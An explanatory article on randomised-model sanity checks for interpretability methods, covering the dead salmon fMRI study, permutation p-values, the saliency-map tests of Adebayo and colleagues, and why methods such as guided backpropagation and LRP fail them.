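# Sanity checks for interpretability methods: testing explanations against randomised models

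## Why an explanation needs a control that can fail

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. A sanity check is a test that an interpretability method must pass before its output counts as evidence. The test is usually a randomised control, in which researchers run the method on a network that has learned nothing, because its internal numbers are random, and see whether the explanation disappears. If it remains, it can hardly have come from anything the network learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test on saliency maps, which score the pixels of an image by their supposed importance to a classifier. Other researchers have since tested most of the field's main tools the same way. The reasoning behind the test is older than these tools, and its best-known example comes from brain imaging.

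### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a 2009 poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, described a brain scan of a dead fish. The team used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity across thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, they had bought the salmon to test the scanner and returned to the data only when one of them needed an example of bad analysis for a seminar. During the scan, they showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The photographs appeared in ten-second blocks, each followed by twelve seconds of rest.

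The software then tested whether each voxel's signal differed between photographs and rest. A voxel counted as active if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the photographs had no effect, fell below 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity. Bennett, Baird and colleagues published a journal article under the same title in 2010, which adds a smaller active region in the spinal column. Because the test compared only photographs with rest, even a living subject's scan would have shown only a response to pictures, not the response to emotions that later retellings often describe.

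The number of tests explains most of the result. A test with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, repeated 8,064 times, yields about eight voxels that appear active from noise alone. The analysis also smoothed the images, which blends each voxel's signal into its neighbours, so false alarms tend to cluster and look like an active brain region. A typical human scan has around 130,000 voxels per volume, which creates far more opportunities for false alarms.

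Statisticians have standard corrections for multiple comparisons. Some limit the probability of any false positive in the scan, while others limit the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. When Bennett and colleagues applied a correction of each kind, no active voxels remained, even at thresholds five times looser than usual. Every major analysis package already included such corrections, but researchers did not always use them. In the five journals that the team surveyed for 2008, between 60% and 75% of fMRI studies had used one. Many of the rest relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, the same method that had produced false positives in the salmon.

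Practice did change. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, surveyed 388 task-based papers from 2017 and found that 95.6% used corrected statistics. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, complain that people still cite the salmon study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, although it was an argument for one step in the analysis, statistical correction. Taylor's team scanned another salmon, this time with a flashing checkerboard, and got the same pattern, with clusters before correction and none after.

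Researchers later applied the same kind of test to the corrections themselves. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) took scans of resting volunteers, analysed them as if the volunteers had been doing a task, and ran three million random group analyses. A method with a nominal 5% error rate should find an effect in about 5% of such analyses. The popular methods that judge whole clusters of voxels found effects well above that rate, largely because they assume a spatial pattern of noise that real scans do not have. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data to estimate what chance would produce instead of assuming a formula, mostly achieved the nominal rate. Where it did not, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced the problem to breathing, heartbeat and other artefacts in the resting scans, which meant that the supposedly empty data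 had some structure. Any control that is assumed to contain no signal carries the same risk, including those used with neural networks.

### What an interpretability method works on

A neural network is a calculation done in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by a table of other numbers (the weights), adds up the products, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero. The resulting list is the network's activation at that layer for that input, and it goes on to the next layer. In a language model, the input is text cut into words and word fragments (tokens), and each token enters the network as its own list of numbers, called its embedding.

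Designers choose a network's architecture, meaning how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect, but they do not choose its weights. An untrained model's weights are set by random initialisation, which draws them at random, commonly from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, as *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017) notes. Training then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error of its output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because the network learns only through changes to its weights, replacing them with random numbers removes what it learned and leaves the architecture unchanged.

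An interpretability method takes a network, some inputs, and usually the activations those inputs produce. Many methods also need labels from the researcher, such as which sentences are positive and which are negative. Depending on the method, the output may be a heat map over a photograph, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, a dictionary of concepts, a diagram of the components that carry out a task, or a sentence in English.

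People tend to judge explanations by whether they make sense, but an explanation can make sense for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. For example, almost any calculation on a photograph's pixels may bring out the outline of a dog, so a heat map that traces the outline can look like a good account of why a classifier answered "dog" even if it doesn't depend on what the classifier learned. Other explanations owe their appeal to the architecture, the researcher's labels, or a method flexible enough to fit whatever it is applied to. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing what the network has learned and checking whether the explanation changes too, but not by inspecting the explanation more closely.

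*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper arguing that the whole field should adopt statistical controls of this sort, takes its central term from the salmon. A "dead salmon" is a full analysis that returns an explanation even though researchers know the system contains no relevant mechanism. The paper's example is BERT, a widely studied language model, with all its weights randomised. When the random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, its activations correlated in a number of places with whether a review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05. A simple classifier trained on the same activations also distinguished positive from negative reviews more accurately than guessing.

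The correlations resemble the false positives in the original dead salmon study. They came from many tests with no correction for multiple comparisons, and such a correction should remove them. It does not help in the harder cases that the paper describes, where an effect is large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with a random network. Those cases need a random network as the baseline instead of chance.

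### A randomisation test, step by step

The comparison needs a null model: a version of the system that lacks the learned structure under study but keeps chosen other properties. Neuroscientists who study the brain's wiring routinely compare a real wiring diagram with scrambled ones. According to *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, the scrambled diagrams most often preserve each region's number of connections. The choice of which properties to keep matters as much as the choice of which to remove, and *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* states that a useful comparison requires the null model to resemble the original "in some meaningful way". For a neural network, the simplest null model has the same architecture and fresh random weights.

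The test itself takes four steps.

1. Choose a statistic T, a single number that says how well the explanation fits. For a classifier that reads sentiment off activations, T could be its accuracy on sentences it has not seen.
2. Run the method on the real, trained model and compute T.
3. Build B null models, each with its own random draw. Run the whole method again on every one of them, including any fitting or searching, and compute T each time.
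4. Work out the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier reaches 81% accuracy on a trained model and that B = 20. The twenty random networks give accuracies, in percent, of 70, 71, 72, 72, 73, 73, 73, 73, 74, 74, 74, 74, 75, 75, 75, 75, 76, 76, 77 and 78. None reaches 81, so p = (1 + 0) / 21, or about 0.048. This is the smallest p-value possible with twenty null models, however far ahead the trained model is. With a hundred null models, the smallest would be 1/101, just under 0.01.

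The added ones look odd at first. It seems more natural to take the plain share of null models that match the real one, which here is 0 out of 20. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this goes wrong. If the trained model were no different from the random ones as far as T is concerned, its score would be just one more draw from the same source. There would be 21 scores, each equally likely to be the highest, so the trained model would come top by luck once in 21 times. A p-value of zero denies that this can happen. The formula counts the real model among the draws and gives the right answer for any B. (Nineteen null models would put the floor at exactly 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.)

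The difference is small for a single test but serious for many. Phipson and Smyth consider a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random reshufflings for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will beat all their reshufflings. Using the plain share gives those 30 genes p-values of zero, which no correction for multiple comparisons can raise.

The same arithmetic applies when interpretability researchers examine thousands of internal features at once. To test 1,000 features at an overall level of 0.05, the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, requires each p-value to be at or below 0.00005, which is possible only with at least 19,999 null models. Researchers can use fewer null models if they let T be the best score across all the features. Each random network then contributes its own best score, and there is only one test to run.

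A small p-value from this procedure means only that the trained model scores higher on T than networks from that particular random family usually do. It does not show that the explanation is correct, and it does not measure the size of the gap, which a researcher has to report separately.

### Chance and the random network

If the trained model in the example yielded 76% instead of 81%, on a test set of 1,000 sentences, half of them positive, it would still beat the 50% expected from guessing by about sixteen standard errors of 1.6 points each. But four of the twenty random networks reached at least 76%, so the randomisation test would give p = 5/21, or about 0.24. The comparison with guessing would show that the activations carry information about sentiment, but the comparison with random networks would give no good evidence that training put it there.

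A network with random weights can still carry information about its input, because its activations depend on that input. Two reviews that share most of their words enter as similar lists of numbers, and multiplying both by the same table of random weights leaves them similar, while reviews with little in common stay apart. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that layers with random Gaussian weights preserve the metric structure of the data (roughly, which inputs lie near each other and which lie far apart) well enough that the original input can be recovered from the activations. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, dispute another of the paper's theorems, about how angles between inputs affect the shrinking of distances, but they agree that random layers preserve distances with high probability.

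So if a property is easy to read off the input, it will often be easy to read off an untrained network as well. A review containing "dreadful" differs from one containing "delightful" before any layer processes them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a comparison with guessing does not separate structure the model computes from structure already present in the input. When the baseline is instead a random network of the same architecture, the result that matters is the trained model's margin over it. In the first version of the example, the random networks average 74%, so that margin is 7 points, compared with 31 points over guessing. A trained network with a small margin may still hold plenty of the information, having inherited nearly all of it from the input.

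The two standards can also give different results on real data. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with human fMRI recordings, testing whether pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activations in the network. At the image size used in training, the correlation with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, was 0.046 for a trained network that classified 75% of test images correctly and 0.045 for an untrained copy that classified 10% correctly. On larger images, the correlation was 0.022 for the trained network and 0.053 for the untrained one. In a later visual area that responds to objects, the trained network matched the brain recordings better than the untrained one.

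All of these correlations are weak. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026) reports that the untrained network's lead depends on how the numbers inside the network are rescaled. Two researchers can both report a comparison with "a random network" but use different baselines because of a setting that neither would think to highlight.

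## Saliency maps on randomised image classifiers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made random networks a familiar baseline in interpretability. It compared the saliency maps of trained image classifiers with those of classifiers whose weights had been randomised or that had been trained on random labels. Nobody knows what the correct map for a real classifier looks like, so the team measured how much the maps changed, not how accurate they were. A map that stays the same when noise replaces the weights cannot help anyone find a fault in those weights.

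### How the methods score a pixel

Let S(x) be the score that a classifier gives to one class, such as "dog", on an image x. Most saliency methods start from the gradient of S, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel is made slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes this gradient by working back from the score to the pixels, multiplying by each layer's weights. Many image classifiers apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, after most layers. During backpropagation, the gradient passes through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive.

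Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small tables of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter computes one number at each position, and that number depends only on a small patch of the image. The numbers from one filter form a coarse picture called a feature map.

In the formulas below, ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and 1[…] equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise.

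| Method | Map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x |
| Gradient times input | x ⊙ ∂S/∂x |
| Integrated gradients | (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα |
| SmoothGrad | (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ), where E is another method's map and gᵢ is random noise |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, but with R_new = 1[R > 0] · 1[f > 0] · R at each ReLU, where R is the backward signal and f the forward value |
| GradCAM | ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ), where Aₖ is a feature map of the last convolutional layer and aₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over its positions |
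| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM ⊙ guided backpropagation |

Plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots, and the other methods mostly try to improve on them. Gradient times input weights each pixel's sensitivity by its brightness. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x̄, usually black, to the real image x. Its scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄). *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this property completeness. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

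Guided backpropagation changes the backward calculation by also discarding negative backward signals at each ReLU, which produces a map that looks like a crisp drawing of the object. GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer, so it produces a coarse map of the important region, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies the two maps to get one that is both localised and detailed.

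### Randomising the weights and the labels

For the parameter randomisation test, the team used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They reset the weights block by block, from the output back to the input, and drew a new map for the same image after each reset. After 17 stages, no trained weights remained. In a variant, they reset one layer at a time and left all the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer alone. The new weights came from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. The team also ran the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

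The data randomisation test uses a network that has learned its weights from shuffled labels, so that a picture of a seven might carry the label "two". The team trained the network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Because the labels had nothing to do with the pictures, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The team then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the two sets of maps look alike, they cannot explain how the properly trained network relates pictures to labels.

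They used four measures of similarity. Two are rank correlations, which compare how the maps order the pixels by score. One uses the signed scores and the other uses their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and the last measure compares the directions of edges in each part of the map. To check that a high value would be meaningful, the team compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 photographs, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

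### What changed and what survived

The gradient and GradCAM passed. Their maps changed substantially as the team reset the upper layers, as maps should if they depend on the weights that determine the classifier's answer.

Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed both tests. Their maps barely changed when the upper layers of Inception v3 were randomised, although the network could no longer classify anything. The original version of the paper wrongly called guided backpropagation completely invariant to the weights. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the error to a bug in the code that kept the maps identical when the early layers changed. In an erratum, Adebayo and colleagues state that randomising the lower layers does distort the map, but that the map from a fully random network still looks very much like the input image. The failure is therefore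 narrower than first reported, but it still covers the upper layers, which turn general visual features into a particular classification.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird in the main example stayed visible through many stages of randomisation, and similarity measures that ignore signs stayed high. When the team kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers. The maps still marked roughly the same pixels as important, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become random. Viewers often cannot see this because saliency maps are commonly displayed using only absolute values. In the label test, integrated gradients also highlighted most of the same parts of a digit when the model had been trained on shuffled labels.

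The choice of measure had already affected the results once. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier short paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), used only rank correlation, averaged over 200 images. There, the maps from the plain gradient and integrated gradients lost some similarity at first but then held steady through the middle stages. As the randomisation approached the lower layers, the plain gradient changed more than any other method. The fuller study superseded that paper, partly in response to criticism.

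"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the surviving maps to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses neither a classifier nor training data, so it would necessarily fail both tests. Yet its output looks strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps and often highlights the features that a person would expect a classifier to use. The paper concludes that methods that fail the tests are unsuitable for debugging a model or explaining what it learned from its data.

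Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounds this test. Critics have also objected to the similarity measures and to randomising the layers from the top down.

### Why a map can look right without the right weights

The simplest case is a linear model, S(x) = w · x, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Its gradient is w for every image. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for noisy copies of an image, so it also gives w. With random weights, both maps are pure noise, so both methods pass the sanity check.

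For integrated gradients, the gradient is the same at every point on the line from the baseline to the image, so it comes out of the integral:

(x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ w dα = (x − x̄) ⊙ w

(The paper prints half this amount, because its derivation has a stray α inside the integral. Completeness shows that the half does not belong there: the scores must add up to S(x) − S(x̄), which is w · (x − x̄). The slip does not affect the argument, since rescaling a map leaves its pattern unchanged.)

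With a black baseline, the map is x ⊙ w, the same as gradient times input. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0.8 and 1. A trained model with weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 gives the map 0, 0, 0.32 and 0.2. Random weights of −0.6, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5 give 0, 0, −0.24 and 0.5. The first two pixels are black and score zero under any weights, so the last two stand out in both maps, although the third pixel's score changes sign. With a white digit on a black background, the same thing happens at hundreds of pixels, and the digit remains recognisable. The team confirmed the effect without a network by multiplying images by random vectors in place of gradients, and the input still dominated the product.

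This does not explain guided backpropagation, which never multiplies by the input. Part of the explanation lies in the convolutional architecture. Consider a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a final step that adds up all the outputs. Let a be 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel (i, j), away from the image's border, is then

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1

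So the gradient at a pixel depends on the image only through the nine on-off values around it. In an area of uniform brightness, the filter gives the same output everywhere, so the nine values are equal and the gradient is constant. The gradient can change only where some of the values differ, which tends to happen at edges.

In a one-dimensional example, a row of pixels goes from dark to bright, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and a filter adds the right-hand neighbour, subtracts twice the pixel itself and adds half the left-hand neighbour. The output is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 within the dark stretch and −2.5 within the bright stretch, so the ReLU is off in both. At the last dark pixel, the output is 5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the ReLU is on. At the first bright pixel, it is 5 − 10 + 0.5 = −4.5, and the ReLU is off again. If the row continues at the same brightness on both sides, the gradient along it is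 0, 0, 0.5, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0. The map marks only the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. A filter with only positive weights would be on at every pixel of this row, and its map would be flat. But among many random filters, some will usually react to a given edge.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

The plain gradient also highlights edges in this small network, yet it passed the test on Inception v3. The results differ because the small network adds its filters' outputs with equal weight, whereas a real classifier multiplies them by further weights, some positive and some negative. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a network with such a layer on top, with every weight drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. They proved that with enough filters,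 guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

The proof starts with a single patch of the image, written as a list of numbers y, and a large set of random filters. A filter w produces a positive output if w · y > 0, meaning that it points roughly the same way as the patch. About half of the filters do. Adding these filters together cancels their components in every other direction, because each component is as likely to be positive as negative. But they all have a positive component along y, so the sum points along y. The random filters in effect reproduce the patch, and putting the patches back in their places reproduces the image.

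A saliency map does not add up the filters equally, however. It multiplies each one by V, the weight connecting that filter's output to the class score. In the plain gradient, V is negative half the time, so the contributions cancel and only noise is left. Guided backpropagation sets the negative values of V to zero, and the contributions that remain all push the same way. If c is the standard deviation of the weights, the average contribution at a patch is

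E[max(V, 0)] × E[w · 1[w · y > 0]] = c/√(2π) × c/√(2π) × y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. The two averages can be multiplied because V and w are independent. The result contains the patch and a constant, and nothing about the class.

Small filters matter here because larger patches require more filters for a good copy. For a 3×3 patch in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters would bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit's patch is the entire image. On 64×64-pixel images, such a network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse copy than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

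Trained weights are not independent random draws, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Training makes filters specialise, often in edges, and patches that do not activate the relevant filters drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the map of a trained network as partial image recovery. Their experiments on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, support this description. They loaded trained weights up to a given layer and left the rest random. The more convolutional layers they loaded, the more of the background disappeared, but loading the final, fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. They also imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

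This account fits the corrected version of the 2018 results well. Resetting the upper layers leaves the filters in place, so the map stays the same. Resetting the lower layers removes the filtering, so the map changes, but it becomes a more complete copy of the photograph.

### Methods that lose the class on the way back

Several other methods also replace the gradient with their own backward rule. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of the layer below, then repeats this for each layer down to the pixels. In one popular version, each unit receives a share in proportion to its positive contribution, and the rule ignores negative contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation use the same rule.

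Sixt and colleagues showed why such maps lose track of the class. Sharing out the score at one layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix, and because the rule keeps only positive contributions, the matrix has no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which can be written as C = cγᵀ, for two fixed vectors c and γ. For any starting vector v,

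Cv = c(γᵀv)

where γᵀv is a single number. The result always points along c, and v can only change its size or sign. Since software rescales maps before displaying them, the starting vector, which holds the information about the class, makes almost no difference to what the viewer sees.

A small example shows how fast explanations for different classes converge. In a network with two units per layer, the rule might send 60% of the first unit's relevance to the first unit below and 40% to the second, and split the second unit's relevance 30% to 70%. All the relevance starts on the first unit to explain "cat", or on the second to explain "dog". After one layer, the two explanations are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). After two, they are (0.48, 0.52) and (0.39, 0.61), and after three, (0.444, 0.556) and (0.417, 0.583). The gap shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer, so after five layers it is about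 0.002. In a real network, the shares differ from layer to layer and depend on the image, which is why different photographs still get different maps.

The ordinary gradient does not have this problem, because negative weights keep different starting vectors apart. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also avoid it, because they only average gradients. The basic version of LRP avoids it as well, because in ReLU networks it amounts to gradient times input.

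Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper classifier) and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. Of the tested methods that modify backpropagation, only DeepLIFT passed. It compares the image with a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When the team removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged as the other methods did. For the converging methods, maps explaining the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, LRP gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

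They suggest several reasons why so few people had noticed the fault. With no correct map to compare against, it is easy to blame the network for an odd explanation. The standard datasets also mostly show one kind of object per picture, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. The fault may also do little harm in some uses. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local tissue features can predict the diagnosis, and the same scan seldom contains evidence for a competing one.

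Neither theory covers all the methods that fail. The image-recovery argument covers guided backpropagation and a close relative, while the convergence theorem covers rules that multiply by non-negative matrices. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for both groups. They argue that these methods all remove negative terms during the backward pass, which brings the result closer to the input. They prove that in a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, any rule of this kind approximately returns the input, under weaker assumptions about the weights than Nie and colleagues needed.

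Zheng and colleagues also draw a more favourable conclusion. They interpret the maps as showing which information from the input reaches the decision, rather than how much each pixel matters to it. That may be a reasonable use for a trained network, where the filters do determine which information gets through. But it means abandoning the claim that made saliency maps attractive, that they could explain why the classifier chose one class over another.

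### How the test spread

Within a few years, researchers were advertising that their methods passed the test. In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) present a method for sharpening GradCAM-style maps and describe it in the subtitle as "sanity preserving". They warn that attempts to get finer detail can lead to failed sanity checks.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the test from classifiers to networks that draw a box around each object in a scene as well as naming it. They tried guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They reset the weights, starting from the output end, and compared maps for 15 images using SSIM and a visual score based on six features, such as whether the random detector's map still traced edges. A higher visual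 score meant that the map was more sensitive to the weights. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on the older SSD. On Faster R-CNN, also an older detector, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1.

Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the method. The way guided backpropagation works explains part of this. They point out that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation never discards negative signals and behaves like the plain gradient. Its good score on that detector is therefore weak evidence of how well it works as people normally use it.

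Their other results are harder to interpret. On a randomised Faster R-CNN, the maps contained a checkerboard pattern, which kept SSIM high even when the pattern had moved across the image. The paper is also inconsistent about which combinations pass. According to the discussion, every method passes the weight test, but the conclusion describes the SSD maps as insensitive to the weights. For the label test, they trained a version of SSD on images of marine debris with random labels and noisy boxes, and none of the methods failed. Because the study used so few images and relied so heavily on visual judgement, it is better evidence that results can vary between architectures than that any one detector is easy to explain.

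*Disentangling Visual Transformers*, by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), presents an image classifier whose class score is a sum of contributions from separate patches of the image, so the saliency map is part of the network's own calculation. In a short subsection, they reset the network's weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and measured the rank correlation and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the old and new maps, ignoring signs. Both correlations dropped below 0.5 and then levelled off.

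Jeanneret and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The design of their network supports that conclusion better than the test does. A low correlation shows that the map depends on the weights, but a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would produce an even lower correlation. To find out whether a map marks the right pixels, researchers need a model whose correct explanation they already know, such as one in which they have planted a defect.

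## The dispute over whether the saliency test is fair

Critics of the 2018 study have objected to four choices in its randomisation test of saliency maps: which scores to compare, how to measure their similarity, which images to use and which weights to reset. The dispute began with integrated gradients, which averages the gradients between a baseline image and the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Its results in the original tests were mixed. Randomising the weights also randomised the signs of its scores, but the saliency map still showed the bird.

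### Zeros that all networks share

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, were among the first to object. Their *A Note About* (2018) responded to a short early paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which had dropped the signs of the scores and compared maps by rank correlation. When integrated gradients uses a black baseline, a black pixel scores exactly zero whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two networks' maps of the same image match on those pixels.

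Rank correlation replaces each score with its position in the ordering, gives tied scores their average position, and then correlates the positions. Suppose an image has 20 pixels, of which 16 are black, and ignore signs. A trained network gives the other four pixels scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a random network gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. On those four pixels the two maps disagree completely, with a correlation of −1. Over the whole image, the 16 zeros share position 8.5 and the other pixels take positions 17 to 20. The mean position is 10.5, so each black pixel lies 2 below it, and the others lie 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5 above it:

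ρ = (16 × 2² + 2 × 6.5 × 9.5 + 2 × 7.5 × 8.5) / (16 × 2² + 6.5² + 7.5² + 8.5² + 9.5²) = 315/325 ≈ 0.97

More generally, if a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the correlation in a large image is about 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²). The formula gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero, which fits Sundararajan and Taly's simulation. It gives 0.98 when 80% are zero.

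They then repeated the test on 50 digits, using only the pixels that were not black. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as they reset the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. It did not reach zero because both maps multiply by each pixel's brightness, so bright pixels tend to score high in both. Two such maps made from random gradients have an average correlation of 0.424, which is therefore a better baseline than zero. By that baseline, the trained network's map was about as similar to a random network's map as two random maps are to each other.

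When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. The black pixels, which score zero, then rank between the negative and positive scores. If there are about as many negative scores as positive ones, the black pixels sit at the mean rank and add nothing to the correlation.

Sundararajan and Taly also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate channels. As the weights became random, parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative, and the continuous strokes broke up. The sum of the scores also shrank towards zero, because the random network no longer gave the digit a high class score. Ordinary displays hide this shrinkage by stretching every map to the full range of brightness. They concluded that the early paper had failed to show that integrated gradients is untrustworthy, but did not conclude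 that the method is trustworthy.

### The scores and the picture

In the full 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues responded to the objection by adding a signed rank correlation and two-colour maps, and they confirmed that the signed correlation falls to zero. They nevertheless stood by their warning, arguing that an analyst who relies on visual inspection could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. They also doubt that mathematical properties such as completeness change how people perceive a map. Sundararajan and Taly had partly conceded the point, writing that "humans consume the visualizations and not the numbers".

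Both sides accept much the same measurements but disagree about what counts as the explanation. Software that uses the signed scores receives information that depends on the model's weights, but a doctor who looks at an unsigned heat map of a scan may not. Neither team tested what viewers infer from the maps, so the size of the practical problem remained unknown.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) separated the two factors in the formula. A local attribution measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, while a global attribution measures how much each pixel contributed to the output. Integrated gradients is usually global, but leaving out the multiplier (the image minus the baseline) makes it local.

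Kokhlikyan and colleagues reset an Inception network layer by layer from the output end, with ten random trials per layer. From the third layer on, the local maps, which leave out the input multiplier, looked random, but the global maps, which include it, did not. The structural similarity index (SSIM) was about half as high for the local maps as for the global ones. The multiplier, which contains no information about the weights, therefore accounted for much of the resemblance to the original maps. Without it, however, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at both versions.

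Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the test on BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Both versions changed as soon as the first layer was randomised. To get one score per token, they summed the scores over each token's embedding. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel when summed, and an embedding has no visible outline to preserve. They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images, but their main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also calculated signed rank correlation for both, and its typical value was close to zero in every case, so the reported difference mostly reflects visible structure.

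### Pictures with only one thing to highlight

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps for a trained and a random network are not always evidence against the saliency method. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to whatever is not background, and its map would then highlight the digit, as would a correct explanation of a trained classifier. They argue that ImageNet photographs, with one centred object, may cause the same problem.

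They propose averaging the comparison over several tasks. Let E(x; M) be the map for image x and network M, let Mₜ be a network trained on task t, and let M′ be a random network. The effect of training on the map is then

Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

where Pr(t | x) is the probability that an image like x came from task t. Yona and Greenfeld derive this from a causal diagram in which the task influences both the trained network and the images, and they call the task a confounder. Strictly speaking, holding the image fixed already removes the influence that runs through the images. The average is still useful because "a trained network" means a different network for each task, and the original test used only one task per dataset.

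Their own tasks reward the trained network for using particular parts of the image. In one, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify which. In another, a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing appeared alongside the digit, and one network was trained to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. The third task paired two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, so the network could ignore the other photograph. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

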